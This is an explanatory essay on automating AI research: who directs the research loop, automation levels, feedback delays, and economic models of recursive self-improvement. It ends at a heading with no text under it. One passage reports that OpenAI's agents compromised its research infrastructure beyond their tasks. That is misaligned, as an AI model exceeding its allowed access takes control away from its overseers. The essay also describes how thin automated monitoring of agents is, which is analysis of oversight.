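# Who controls the AI research loop, and how feedback speed affects AI progress

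## What the research loop is and what controlling it means

AI research and development (AI R&D) is how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic turn one generation of AI models into the next. It runs as a loop in which somebody chooses a question, designs a test, builds it, runs it on a large number of computer chips, reads the result and uses it to choose the next question. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people at the company did this work much as any technology company would until 2023, then began pasting in snippets of code from chatbots. They now hand hours of work at a time to AI agents, which take many actions in a row towards a goal, such as editing files, starting programs and reading the output.

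Researchers call the far end of this trend recursive self-improvement. Broadly, the term covers any AI system that improves the process by which people make its successors. In the full sense, which Anthropic uses, it means an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and Anthropic says it has not reached that point. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the company from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

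Many safety researchers fear the full version because work on making AI systems follow human intentions may not keep up with a sudden rise in the systems' other capabilities (Fortune, 2026). How near that is depends on who makes the decisions in the loop and how quickly the results of each decision come back. Outsiders have little evidence about either. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence as depending almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

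### One idea on its way round the loop

In June 2026, Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, published _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_, which divides what a leading AI company does into six categories and more than sixty tasks. The categories are decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. O*NET is a US database that breaks ordinary jobs into tasks.

Training a language model means feeding it an enormous quantity of text and adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts that text well. In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a researcher proposes putting the most carefully written documents last, instead of spreading them evenly throughout training, suspecting that the model would learn more that way.

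At the *decide* phase, the idea competes with others for chips and people's time. An AI system could rank the candidates, but OpenAI writes in *Research acceleration* (2026) that people "still set our research priorities". The idea must therefore wait for a person with a budget, and that wait may be getting longer because ideas are now easier to come up with. Anthropic's staff, working with the company's Claude models, now come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue.

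*Design* turns the hunch into a test that could show it is wrong. The plan has to set the size of the trial models, hold everything except document order constant, pick a score and fix in advance how large a difference would count. A researcher or an agent could write it. In an April 2026 project on whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one, Anthropic let agents design every experiment, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. A plan might take a person a day and an agent a few minutes, unless it depends on a result that isn't in yet.

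In the next stage, *build*, somebody assembles the dataset and writes the code that grades documents for quality and feeds them to the model in the new order. Agents do most of this work at Anthropic, which attributes to Claude more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026. The code must then be reviewed, and although an automated reviewer reads each proposed change at Anthropic, human review has still become a bottleneck.

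The chips are used in *run*, where Epoch includes three kinds of work: monitoring training runs and fixing them when they fail, maintaining the hardware, and keeping deployed models reliable. The document-order test needs at least two small training runs, one in the usual order and one in the new order, and someone to notice if either crashes overnight. An agent is well suited to overnight monitoring, but both people and agents have to wait for free chips and then for hours of training.

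Suppose the new order scores slightly higher. That may mean nothing, since two runs that differ only in their random starting numbers also get different scores. In the *analyse* phase, an agent can do the statistics and propose a repeat, and the delay comes from running the repeat. Someone must then judge whether to believe the result, and in particular whether it would hold in a vastly larger model. Anthropic counts knowing which results to trust among the things people still do better than AI.

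*Communicate* means getting the finding to whoever plans the next big training run. An agent can write the memo, and Epoch's researchers suspect that AI systems may not need memos if they can pass findings to one another another way. The planner still has to read the memo and decide whether to act on it, which returns the idea to the decide phase at a much higher cost. Research taste, meaning skill at choosing which problems and experiments are worth the effort, matters most at points like this. Epoch's researchers deliberately divided these tasks more finely in their list because people disagree about them.

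Most of what agents take over in this story is execution, meaning work towards a goal that someone else has set. Direction-setting is deciding which problems to work on, what counts as success and which results to act on. It happens mostly in the decide phase, but whoever sets the passing score in the design phase or dismisses a result in the analyse phase is also setting direction. Anthropic compares the difference to the stages of a career. A new engineer is asked to fix a broken export button, a more experienced one has to find a method for dealing with a network that slows down under load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic says Claude can now find the method for a vaguely worded problem, but that large gaps remain in how well it chooses goals.

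Epoch acknowledges one limit of its map, which lists the tasks human researchers do. If AI systems came to make progress in ways nothing like human research, the map would miss that progress completely.

### Capability, delegation and control

Arguments about automated research tend to confuse capability, delegation, and control. Capability is what an AI system can do when someone lets it attempt a task. Delegation is the set of decisions people leave to the system in practice. Control is the power to set goals, allocate computing power, accept or reject results, and stop the work.

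In the document-order test, two team leaders could make different use of the same agent, one that can read the first results and choose a sensible second experiment. One leader gives it a fixed list of twenty runs and asks for a table at the end, although it could have chosen the runs itself. The other lets it choose each run over a weekend, based on the result of the last one. She has delegated the choice of experiments but kept control, because she set the question, capped the number of chips, and can stop the job at any time or reject the findings. Both teams use the same model, so no test of the model would reveal which team had delegated more of its decisions.

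Agents can also do things that nobody delegated. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, which went beyond anything it had asked of them. The company still had the power to stop them. It temporarily shut down the container service that it used for training (containers are isolated software environments in which programs run), then restored it with heavy restrictions.

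Control can be thin, however. A manager who may reject any result but has time to read one in fifty has formal power over all of them and practical power over very few. Figures that Anthropic released in September 2026 give an idea of the proportions. As Mint reports, every action by the company's agents passes through an automated monitor before it takes effect, and a second system, which examines what agents have already done, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 a week reach a human being. So people at Anthropic have delegated most of the checking as well, and their control over individual actions is only as good as the software that decides what they see. (Their control over the whole, the power to switch the agents off, doesn't depend on reading transcripts, except that somebody has to know when to use it.)

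### Levels of automation

Epoch AI rates how far the handover has gone for each task on its list, on a scale from 0 to 5. Anthropic uses the same scale for its own R&D, and press accounts of its figures label the levels AL0 to AL5, for "automation level". The last column below gives the levels for the invented example.

| Level | Who does what | The document-order test |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | AI adds nothing | The researcher works alone |
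| AL1, marginal | AI helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | The researcher asks a chatbot what others have tried |
| AL2, assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person drives and reviews everything | An agent drafts the sorting code and the researcher checks all of it |
| AL3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces | An agent writes the code and runs the comparison, with the researcher specifying each stage |
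| AL4, leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | Asked whether document order matters, an agent plans the test, runs it and reports; the researcher corrects its course and signs off |
| AL5, autonomous | AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement | An agent notices that the model learns poorly from its best text, devises a new order, tests it and puts it into the next training run |

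An incident at Anthropic looks like a real case of AL4. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer pointed Claude at the problem with some text and access to the machines. Claude tried one setting after another, traced the crashes to a single obscure debugging option, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with the two to three days the company would normally expect. Anthropic does not assign the episode a level, but it matches AL4's division of labour, in which a person sets the problem and the AI works out how to solve it.

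Anthropic put 26% of its AI R&D at AL4 in August 2026 and none at AL5, so it has no real example of AL5. According to Mint, AL5 would mean an AI system that finds a problem, decides what to do about it, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it, all without a person. That is slightly stricter than Epoch's wording, which allows "little" human involvement at the top level. An agent that restarts crashed jobs every night and sends its engineer a monthly summary would probably count as autonomous under Epoch's definition, but it would be arguable under Anthropic's.

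Epoch calls its ratings on this scale "quite subjective". The scale also rates each task separately, so a company could have nearly all of its sixty-odd tasks at AL5, and people would still be directing the research if the choice of what to scale up were at AL1. Nobody, including Epoch, knows which tasks AI would have to take over before runaway progress began. The levels describe how much of a task is delegated to AI, which is different from how well people control or understand the work. A task can be at AL5 on machines that a person can switch off at any moment, or at AL3 under a researcher who no longer understands the code she is putting together.

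OpenAI has set itself two milestones. In September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first, an "automated research intern". This is a system that does well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person several days. The second, which it hopes to reach by March 2028, is an "automated AI researcher" that would advance both deep learning and alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) while working "under human supervision".

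The intern belongs around AL3 and AL4. "Under human direction" is close to Epoch's phrase for AL3, while a system that carries a three-day task from request to result with only occasional corrections would be at AL4. OpenAI's usage records don't show which level is right, because people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, but a supervisor at AL4 also steps in. In either case, the intern carries out tasks that somebody else has already defined well, and defining them is a good part of the research.

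The automated researcher is harder to place. Human supervision suggests AL4 and, read literally, rules out AL5. But OpenAI does not say whether the researcher would choose its own problems, how long its projects would run or how often its supervisor would intervene. The definition would fit a system that spends a month on a project OpenAI chose. It would also fit a system that draws up the research programme and asks a person to approve it, which would leave people with a much smaller part in setting direction. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was no more exact when he announced both goals in October 2025. He spoke of "an intern-level AI research assistant" and "a legitimate AI researcher", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. Full recursive self-improvement lies beyond both milestones, since it would require AL5 in every task involved in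 making a successor. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to get there safely.

### Three delays

Feedback latency is the time from a decision to the result that informs the next decision. AI research has at least three such delays, of different lengths, and shortening one does not automatically shorten the others.

A code change or a small experiment produces a result in minutes to days. Anthropic gives each new model a test made up almost entirely of such quick experiments. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model, rewrites it to run faster, times it and tries again. The goal and the measure of success stay fixed. Anthropic calls the test a miniature version of an experimental research loop.

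A large training run takes weeks to months, though companies rarely publish the exact lengths. Staff watch intermediate scores and can abandon a run that is going badly, but they don't get the final result until the run ends. Researchers use small experiments largely to avoid this wait, but even many results from small models may not show what a large one will do. The method that Anthropic's agents found for supervising a stronger model did well in the experiment, then failed to transfer cleanly to models of the size the company sells. The document-order idea could have the same problem.

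The longest delay, usually months, is the time between starting work on an improved model and using that model to help build the next one. In that time, the company has to train and test the model, approve it for internal use and connect it to staff tools, and staff have to learn what they can trust it with. Staff can start using the model before its public launch, and Anthropic's charts mark internal access to its model Claude Mythos Preview separately from the release. Recursive self-improvement depends more directly on this delay than on the other two, because a better model can't speed up research until researchers or other AI systems are using it.

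Latency differs from throughput, which is how much work a team completes per unit of time. A laboratory that doubles its chips can run twenty week-long experiments at once instead of ten, which doubles its throughput, but a researcher who needs one answer before asking the next question still waits a week.

Some of the delay in small experiments comes from results waiting for someone to read them. Suppose a run takes six hours. A researcher who starts one at 9 a.m. can start another at 3 p.m., but the second finishes at 9 p.m., after she has gone home, so she completes two runs a day. An agent allowed to choose the next run can complete four, with the same chips and no better model. A company that wants faster answers therefore has a reason to let the agent choose experiments, even if it chooses slightly worse than the researcher would.

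## Theory: how the strength and delay of feedback set the pace

An AI agent that finishes four experiments a day instead of two speeds up research, so the next model may arrive sooner. Progress keeps accelerating only if that better model speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down. Economists and AI researchers have written several mathematical models of this condition. Their equations use nearly the same ratio of these two effects and account separately for the time an improvement takes to feed back into research.

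### The ratio that decides whether gains grow

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) describes the whole system that produces AI models, including its people, computers and review procedures. He measures capability by the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard, so capability rises as the cost falls. Five quantities determine how capability changes. The values in the last column are invented for the example that follows.

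| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research productivity | The pace that people, chips and money would set without AI's help | With AI's help included, progress runs at v = 1 unit a year |
| Recursive gain, a | How much a more capable model could raise research productivity if nothing got in the way | 6 |
| Operational closure, χ | The share of that gain that survives review, testing and integration into the next model | 0.5 |
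| Frontier hardening, σ | How quickly further progress gets harder as capability rises | 2 |
| Delay, τ | The time before an improvement returns as higher research productivity | Six months |

Suppose a company finds an improvement that cuts the cost of those tasks by 1%. It has used up one of the easier ideas, so with σ at 2 its research productivity falls by 2%. The better model also helps its researchers. With a at 6, that help could raise productivity by 6%, but some of the gain is lost before the next model is built, because code waits for review, results fail to replicate or nobody can run a change safely. With χ at 0.5, half of the gain survives and productivity rises by 3%. The company ends up about 1% more productive than before, so its next improvement comes a little sooner and has the same effect.

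Burtsev writes this comparison as R = χa/σ and calls R the recursive reproduction number. In this example, R is 0.5 × 6 ÷ 2, or 1.5. The threshold is 1, as it is for the reproduction number of an epidemic. When R is above 1, a small extra gain grows from one development cycle to the next. When R is below 1, the extra gain fades, although capability itself keeps rising as long as people and chips continue to add to it.

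In the basic model, adding chips or researchers does not change R. More chips or researchers speed up progress, but faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and the two effects cancel out. A company could improve its models very quickly with R at 0.5 by spending a great deal, so a steep line on a benchmark chart is poor evidence that AI research has begun to accelerate itself.

Closure is the share of the potential gain that reaches the next model, which is different from autonomy. In a laboratory where a person approves every change, quick and good reviewers might let 80% of the gain through. With the other values as before, R is then 2.4. In a second laboratory, agents might work without any human involvement, but most of their changes fail evaluation or break something else. If only 20% of the gain gets through, R is 0.6. So gains can amplify while people hold a veto over every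 change, and removing people doesn't guarantee amplification. Burtsev adds that closure may fall as the volume of work rises, because human reviewers and test machines have limited capacity. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, which is one example of a limit that could keep closure low.

### What a shorter delay changes

The delay in this model is close to the longest of the three described earlier, the time between starting work on an improved model and using that model in research. Because of it, the help that researchers get today reflects the capability of some months ago. If a gain is growing, it was smaller then, so a long delay means that researchers are always working with the benefit of a smaller gain. Burtsev expresses this in an equation for λ, the yearly rate at which a small gain grows:

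λ + vσ = vσR · exp(−λτ)

The last term, exp(−λτ), is the size of the gain one delay ago as a fraction of its size now. In the example, vσ is 2 per year, and these are the solutions.

| Delay | λ when R = 1.5 | Time for the gain to double | λ when R = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.43 | 1.6 years | −0.22 |
| Three months | 0.59 | 1.2 years | −0.28 |
| None | 1.0 | 8 months | −0.40 |

With R at 1.5, halving the delay from six months to three raises the growth rate by nearly 40%. Doubling the speed of research while keeping the six-month delay raises it slightly less, to λ = 0.55. Further increases in speed add less and less. A gain can multiply by at most R on each pass through the loop, and a six-month delay allows at most two passes a year, so λ can never exceed ln(R)/τ, which is 0.81 here. Ten times the original research speed would raise λ to only 0.74. A company with enormous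 numbers of chips would therefore have to shorten the delay to progress much faster.

With R at 0.8, the gain fades however short the delay is. A shorter delay makes it fade sooner, because with a long delay researchers keep benefiting from the earlier, larger gain. In this model, then, the delay determines how fast amplification happens but not whether it happens.

That result assumes that the delay changes while everything else stays fixed, which a company may not be able to arrange. Suppose the laboratory with R at 0.8 automates its testing and integration. This shortens its cycle, but it also lets more of its improvements reach the next model. If closure, χ, rises from 0.27 to 0.35, R rises from 0.8 to 1.05 and gains begin to grow. The growth comes from the higher closure rather than the shorter delay, but the same decision caused both changes. Shorter cycles might also raise the value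 of a, if agents are more useful in research where results come back quickly.

The effect could also run the other way. A company that halves its delay by cutting back on review might let more faulty changes through, so fewer real improvements would survive. If χ fell from 0.5 to 0.3, R would drop from 1.5 to 0.9 and amplification would end. Burtsev acknowledges such a connection for computing power, which can raise closure, strengthen the gain or shorten cycles. Speed and threshold are separate in his equation, but he has no measurements of how far these quantities move together, so it remains a guess that they are separate in companies.

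Even crossing the threshold would be hard to notice. At R = 1.05 with a six-month delay and the same research speed, λ is about 0.05, so a small gain takes roughly 14 years to double, which is too slow to distinguish from ordinary progress by watching benchmark scores.

### Scenarios with assumed numbers

Burtsev uses the model to simulate decades of progress towards two milestones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means broad competence across a chosen set of important tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) means much higher performance on them. He assumes that current methods have a limit, that AGI lies halfway to it from today and that ASI lies 80% of the way. Hardening rises steeply near the limit, closure starts at 0.5 and increases with capability, and the delay is always six months. Only the recursive gain varies between simulations. The second column below follows from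 his formula.

| Recursive gain a | R at the start | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

These dates follow from the assumptions, and Burtsev says they aren't forecasts. He chose the 24 years in the first row to put AGI at 2050, in line with surveys of experts, and he picked the six-month delay as plausible. There are no direct empirical estimates for the recursive gain, the steepness with which closure rises, or the exponent that sets how quickly progress gets harder. The two most dramatic rows also begin with R well above 1, so they assume that AI research is already amplifying itself in 2026.

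The pattern across the rows is more useful than the dates. At a gain of 0.5, feedback brings AGI forward by almost three years, although R never gets near 1. At a gain of 3, R rises only slightly above 1 and falls back well before AGI, yet AGI arrives 11 years earlier than it would without feedback. In the bottom row, the whole step from AGI to ASI takes less than one six-month delay. Nothing learned after AGI can feed back before ASI arrives, so the improvements that drive this step all date from before AGI. A company that waited for AGI before deciding whether to slow down would have very little time left.

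In every scenario, R eventually falls below 1 as progress nears the limit. A new architecture or training method could raise the limit and start another burst of progress.

Improvements also spread between companies. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each picks up another 0.4 from the other through published ideas, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Gains would fade in either laboratory alone, but the pair has a joint R of 1.1. Gains could therefore grow across the industry even if one company deliberately held its own R below 1. In one of Burtsev's illustrations, closed laboratories with a delay of about four months take 6.1 years to get from AGI to ASI, while an open group with a six-month delay and less research effort takes 2.8 years. He changed several settings between the two cases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of delay, but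 it shows that stronger exchange can outweigh a faster internal cycle.

### Estimating the strength of today's feedback

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to quantify the current feedback loop. Tom Cunningham works at METR, and most of his co-authors are university economists. They ask under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration.

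They draw the research process as a diagram of arrows and give each arrow an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives its strength. If a 1% improvement in algorithms made models 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capable models made algorithmic discoveries come 0.8% faster, the loop would have a strength of 0.4. Because the elasticities are multiplied, one weak arrow weakens the entire loop.

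Better algorithms also affect the search for further algorithms directly, by making the next discovery easier or harder. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found this direct effect far too weak to sustain growth by itself. Progress accelerates if the direct effect and the loop through AI capability add up to more than 1, so AI's contribution has to exceed the shortfall caused by growing difficulty. This is essentially Burtsev's ratio of gain to hardening, and he describes the two conditions as closely related. The condition contains no delay, so it covers whether progress would accelerate but not how quickly.

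Cunningham and colleagues then split the loop into three numbers whose product must exceed 1:

- *The return to research* compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research inputs. They take both to be roughly threefold a year, which gives a return of 1.
- *The effect of better algorithms on capability* comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Each 2.7-fold increase in training compute has gone with about 6.5 extra points, and they assume that an equal improvement in algorithms does the same.
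- *The effect of capability on research* is the extra research effort that one more ECI point brings. They have almost no direct evidence for this number, so they work out how large it would need to be. One divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, so each point would have to make research about 15% more productive.

For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At the time of that release, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. More recently, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% a point, which makes the strength of the whole loop about 0.56. To meet the 15% condition over the same 16 points, AI would have had to make research more than nine times as productive. The paper's statement that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough"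 is based on this calculation.

Several of the inputs are uncertain. The fourfold figure is the staff's own estimate and, according to Cunningham and colleagues, very likely too high. It also concerns a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the one at the end of the 16 points. Engineers' work is only part of research, so a fourfold gain there would mean a smaller gain overall. These problems, except perhaps the mismatch of models, suggest that the true figure is below 9%.

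However, 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, each of those last four points would have raised it by about 19%, and the loop would already have passed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point is probably rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

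The threshold depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who put progress across all of AI development at tenfold a year. Using that estimate and leaving the other numbers unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7% a point, so 9% would be enough. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold, to about 23% if inputs had grown fivefold a year while algorithms improved threefold. Such growth is plausible, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. "Not currently strong enough" is therefore a reasonable reading of the middle estimates, but the data are too imprecise to establish it.

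The calculation also treats better algorithms as a substitute for more compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that recent algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones. If this continued, a company that stopped adding compute would gain less from each new algorithm than the index suggests, and the loop's strength would be below 0.56.

### Fast progress in some skills and not in others

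A feedback loop in AI research requires only the abilities useful for that research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow capabilities from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. A model might become very good at making training code run faster, which a computer can check within minutes, but barely improve at running a hospital department, where good data are scarce and results take months. Algorithmic progress could then accelerate with little effect on the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all abilities, although a system built for narrow work might discover something of general use, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

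Progress within AI research could be uneven too. Suppose training depends on two procedures that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the compute for that procedure to almost nothing, the total would only halve. Progress would speed up while that procedure improved, then stall until AI could help with the other. METR found a similar pattern in the returns to spending when it set agents to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents made cheap gains early on, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run.

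Better models also bring in revenue that pays for more chips and data. This revenue loop could sustain an acceleration even if the research loop alone could not, but Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be slower and leave it out of their estimate.

### Software progress after full automation

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, starts from a later point, when AI systems can do all the work of AI research. It examines what would happen if the number of chips then stayed the same. A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves software faster and faster. Software here means everything except the chips, including algorithms, training data and the tools that surround a model.

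Its toy example begins with one AI system that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that needs 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows until it peters out. If they instead need 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the workforce doubles each time, so progress accelerates only when each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the last.

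Forethought expresses this with r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. In the simplest case, r is Burtsev's R without the separate closure term, which full automation makes unnecessary. Estimates for particular fields range from 0.8 for computer chess to 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. For AI software generally, Forethought suggests a range of about 1 to 4, then lowers it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips for their experiments and automated researchers would not.

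Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60%. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a less formal note, puts it at about 50%. The evidence hardly supports more confidence than that, since every one of these ranges has 1 inside it or at its edge, and much of the data behind them uses the number of researchers as a stand-in for research effort.

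Davidson and Houlden account for diminishing returns in two ways. The value of r is already lower in a field where ideas run out quickly, and they also assume that r falls with every doubling until it reaches zero at a ceiling. They place this ceiling between a million and ten quadrillion times the efficiency of the first fully automated system, and call the distance to it a "massive remaining uncertainty". Their simulations give about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years would. Much of the speed comes from the initial handover to AI, which they expect to make software progress about eight times faster than it was in 2020–2024. Progress could therefore be very fast for a while even with r below 1.

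In the same simulations, Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses to understand a new development, check its safety or assess the legal risk. Their percentages describe how fast the technology could advance if people chose not to intervene or had lost the ability to.

Two other loops look stronger than the software one. AI could design better chips, and robots could build more of them. Forethought thinks chip design alone has about a 65% chance of sustaining an acceleration, chip production about 80%, and all the loops together about 90%. But a new chip design has to be manufactured and a new factory has to be built, so these loops have much longer delays than the software loop.

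### The time it takes to retrain a model

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether training time would limit AI progress. In March 2025 a leading model took about three months to train, and progress might stall if every generation needed that long. The note argues that a company could use some of its progress to shorten training. If training became twice as efficient, the company could train an equally good model in half the time instead of a better model in the same time.

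On the note's central estimate, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, it has to double six times, because one doubling is needed to halve the training time. The acceleration is about 20% slower but still happens. Where feedback is so strong that one doubling would otherwise be enough, retraining raises the requirement to two, so the delay matters most in the fastest scenarios.

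This adds a tradeoff that Burtsev's equation leaves out. To shorten the delay, a company uses efficiency that could have gone into a more capable model, which weakens the gain from each cycle.

A simple simulation in the same note shows a larger slowdown, because training starts out long and has to get shorter while progress is already fast. The table gives the months until the simulated level of software becomes infinite, which can't happen in reality but allows a comparison.

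| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The table overstates the effect of delay, because the simulations with retraining use only half of the chips for research and the other half for training, while the simulations without it use all of them for research. Still, the results suggest that a company that had cut its training runs to a month before automating research would see a much faster acceleration than one still training for a hundred days.

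The runaway result also needs the delay to keep shrinking. If every improvement took at least three months to feed back, research productivity would always depend on the AI of three months earlier, and progress could not become infinitely fast in a finite time. Forethought expects training runs to get shorter as algorithms improve, and notes that changes to prompts and tools need no retraining. But it concedes that keeping r above 1 might use up all the efficiency gains, leaving none to shorten runs. Halving the training time on the same chips also works only if the company can divide the training among them well enough. If it can't, Forethought accepts that retraining could slow an explosion much more.

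## Theory: the slowest step in a research cycle

Long training runs delay each new model, but most AI research happens in shorter cycles of building, running, analysing and deciding. AI agents speed up some of these steps much more than others. The slow steps then take up most of the cycle and limit how much shorter it can get.

### Amdahl's law and a ten-day cycle

Suppose a cycle takes ten days: four to build the experiment, three to run it, two to analyse the result and one to decide what comes next. The team then adopts agents that build ten times faster and analyse five times faster. Building and analysis now take 0.4 days each, while running and deciding still take four days in total. The cycle shrinks to 4.8 days, so the team completes about 2.1 times as many cycles a year.

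The computer engineer Gene Amdahl described this limit for computers in the 1960s, and it holds for any process whose steps follow one another:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + …)

Here f is a step's share of the original time and s is how many times faster the step becomes. For the ten-day cycle, the sum is 0.4/10 + 0.3/1 + 0.2/5 + 0.1/1, or 0.48, so the speed-up is 1/0.48, or about 2.1.

| Version of the cycle | Length | Speed-up |
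|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 days | 1 |
| With the agents | 4.8 days | 2.1 |
| Building and analysis take no time at all | 4 days | 2.5 |
| With the agents, and deciding takes half as long | 4.3 days | 2.3 |
| With the agents, and running takes half as long | 3.3 days | 3.0 |

Building was the longest step before the team used agents, but it now takes only 8% of the cycle, while running takes over 60%. Making the agents another ten times faster at building would save less than nine hours. Halving the running time would save a day and a half, which is more than the team could gain from perfect coding and analysis.

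Amdahl's law is a common objection to forecasts of extremely fast progress. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies it to *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast in which AI speeds up AI research 25-fold once it matches the best human researchers, and 250-fold once it far surpasses them. Speed-ups that large require nearly every activity in AI research to get faster. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* gives an example with 200 activities. If AI offers little help with ten of them, and those ten make up 1% of the work, research can speed up at most 100-fold.

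Amdahl's law limits only the number of cycles, though, and progress also depends on how much a team learns from each one. The *AI 2027* forecasters made this point in reply to the objection. An AI system that didn't speed up building could still more than double the pace of research by choosing much better experiments. In the ten-day example, instant building and analysis allow 2.5 times as many cycles. If each cycle also taught the team three times as much, progress would be 7.5 times as fast.

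The critic replied that AI agents will probably become good at building experiments long before they become good at choosing them, and that research involves too many different activities for excellence in one to make up for delays in the rest. A follow-up, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, concedes that the original post misread what the forecast meant by a superhuman AI researcher, but still finds the highest speed-ups hard to believe. The point about timing seems more important for the next few years. Agents that write code well but choose experiments badly can only save time, so the limits in the table apply to them in full.

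### More trials or more rounds

A team can complete more experiments a month by running more in parallel or by shortening each cycle, but the two methods don't produce the same progress.

Suppose a team searches for a better way to train a model by trying several independent changes each round, keeping the best one and building the next round on it. The gains from individual changes follow a bell curve centred on zero, so the average change achieves nothing. The best of 10 changes gains 1.54 standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) on average, and the best of 20 gains 1.87.

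Ten rounds of 10 trials therefore gain about 15.4. Doubling the trials in each round raises the gain to 18.7, while doubling the number of rounds raises it to 30.8. Both plans use 200 trials. To gain 30.8 in only ten rounds, the team would need roughly 570 trials a round, 57 times the original number. Adding rounds helps more because a trial can build on results from earlier rounds but not on those of trials running beside it.

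*Does AI speed up research?* applies a similar idea to AI agents, comparing them to a robot that picks apples cheaply but can reach only the low branches. As of March 2026, agents seemed able to find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of a professional's work. Running an agent twice did not produce two weeks' worth, because the first run had already found most of the improvements the agent could find.

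The search makes generous assumptions: trials are independent, gains add up without interfering with one another, every gain is measured perfectly, and good ideas never become scarcer. The table relaxes the last assumption by making the available gains smaller with each round.

| Plan | No shrinkage | Gains shrink 10% a round | Gains shrink 20% a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds of 10 trials | 15.4 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
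| 10 rounds of 20 trials | 18.7 | 12.2 | 8.3 |
| 20 rounds of 10 trials | 30.8 | 13.5 | 7.6 |

The two larger plans do equally well when gains shrink by about 14% a round. Above that rate, so little is left to find in later rounds that the team does better by searching more thoroughly in the early ones. Shorter cycles are therefore most valuable in research where each result opens up new possibilities, and less valuable where a team is using up a fixed stock of ideas.

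Speed can also reduce accuracy. A team might halve its cycle time by testing changes on a small model when it cares about their effect on a large one. If scores on the small model correlate at 0.5 with gains on the large one, on average only half of the apparent gain appears on the large model. Twenty quick rounds then produce a total gain of 15.4, the same as ten slower, fully accurate rounds. With a weaker correlation, the faster team makes less progress than the slower one, and it may not find out until it trains a large model.

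### Human decisions and review

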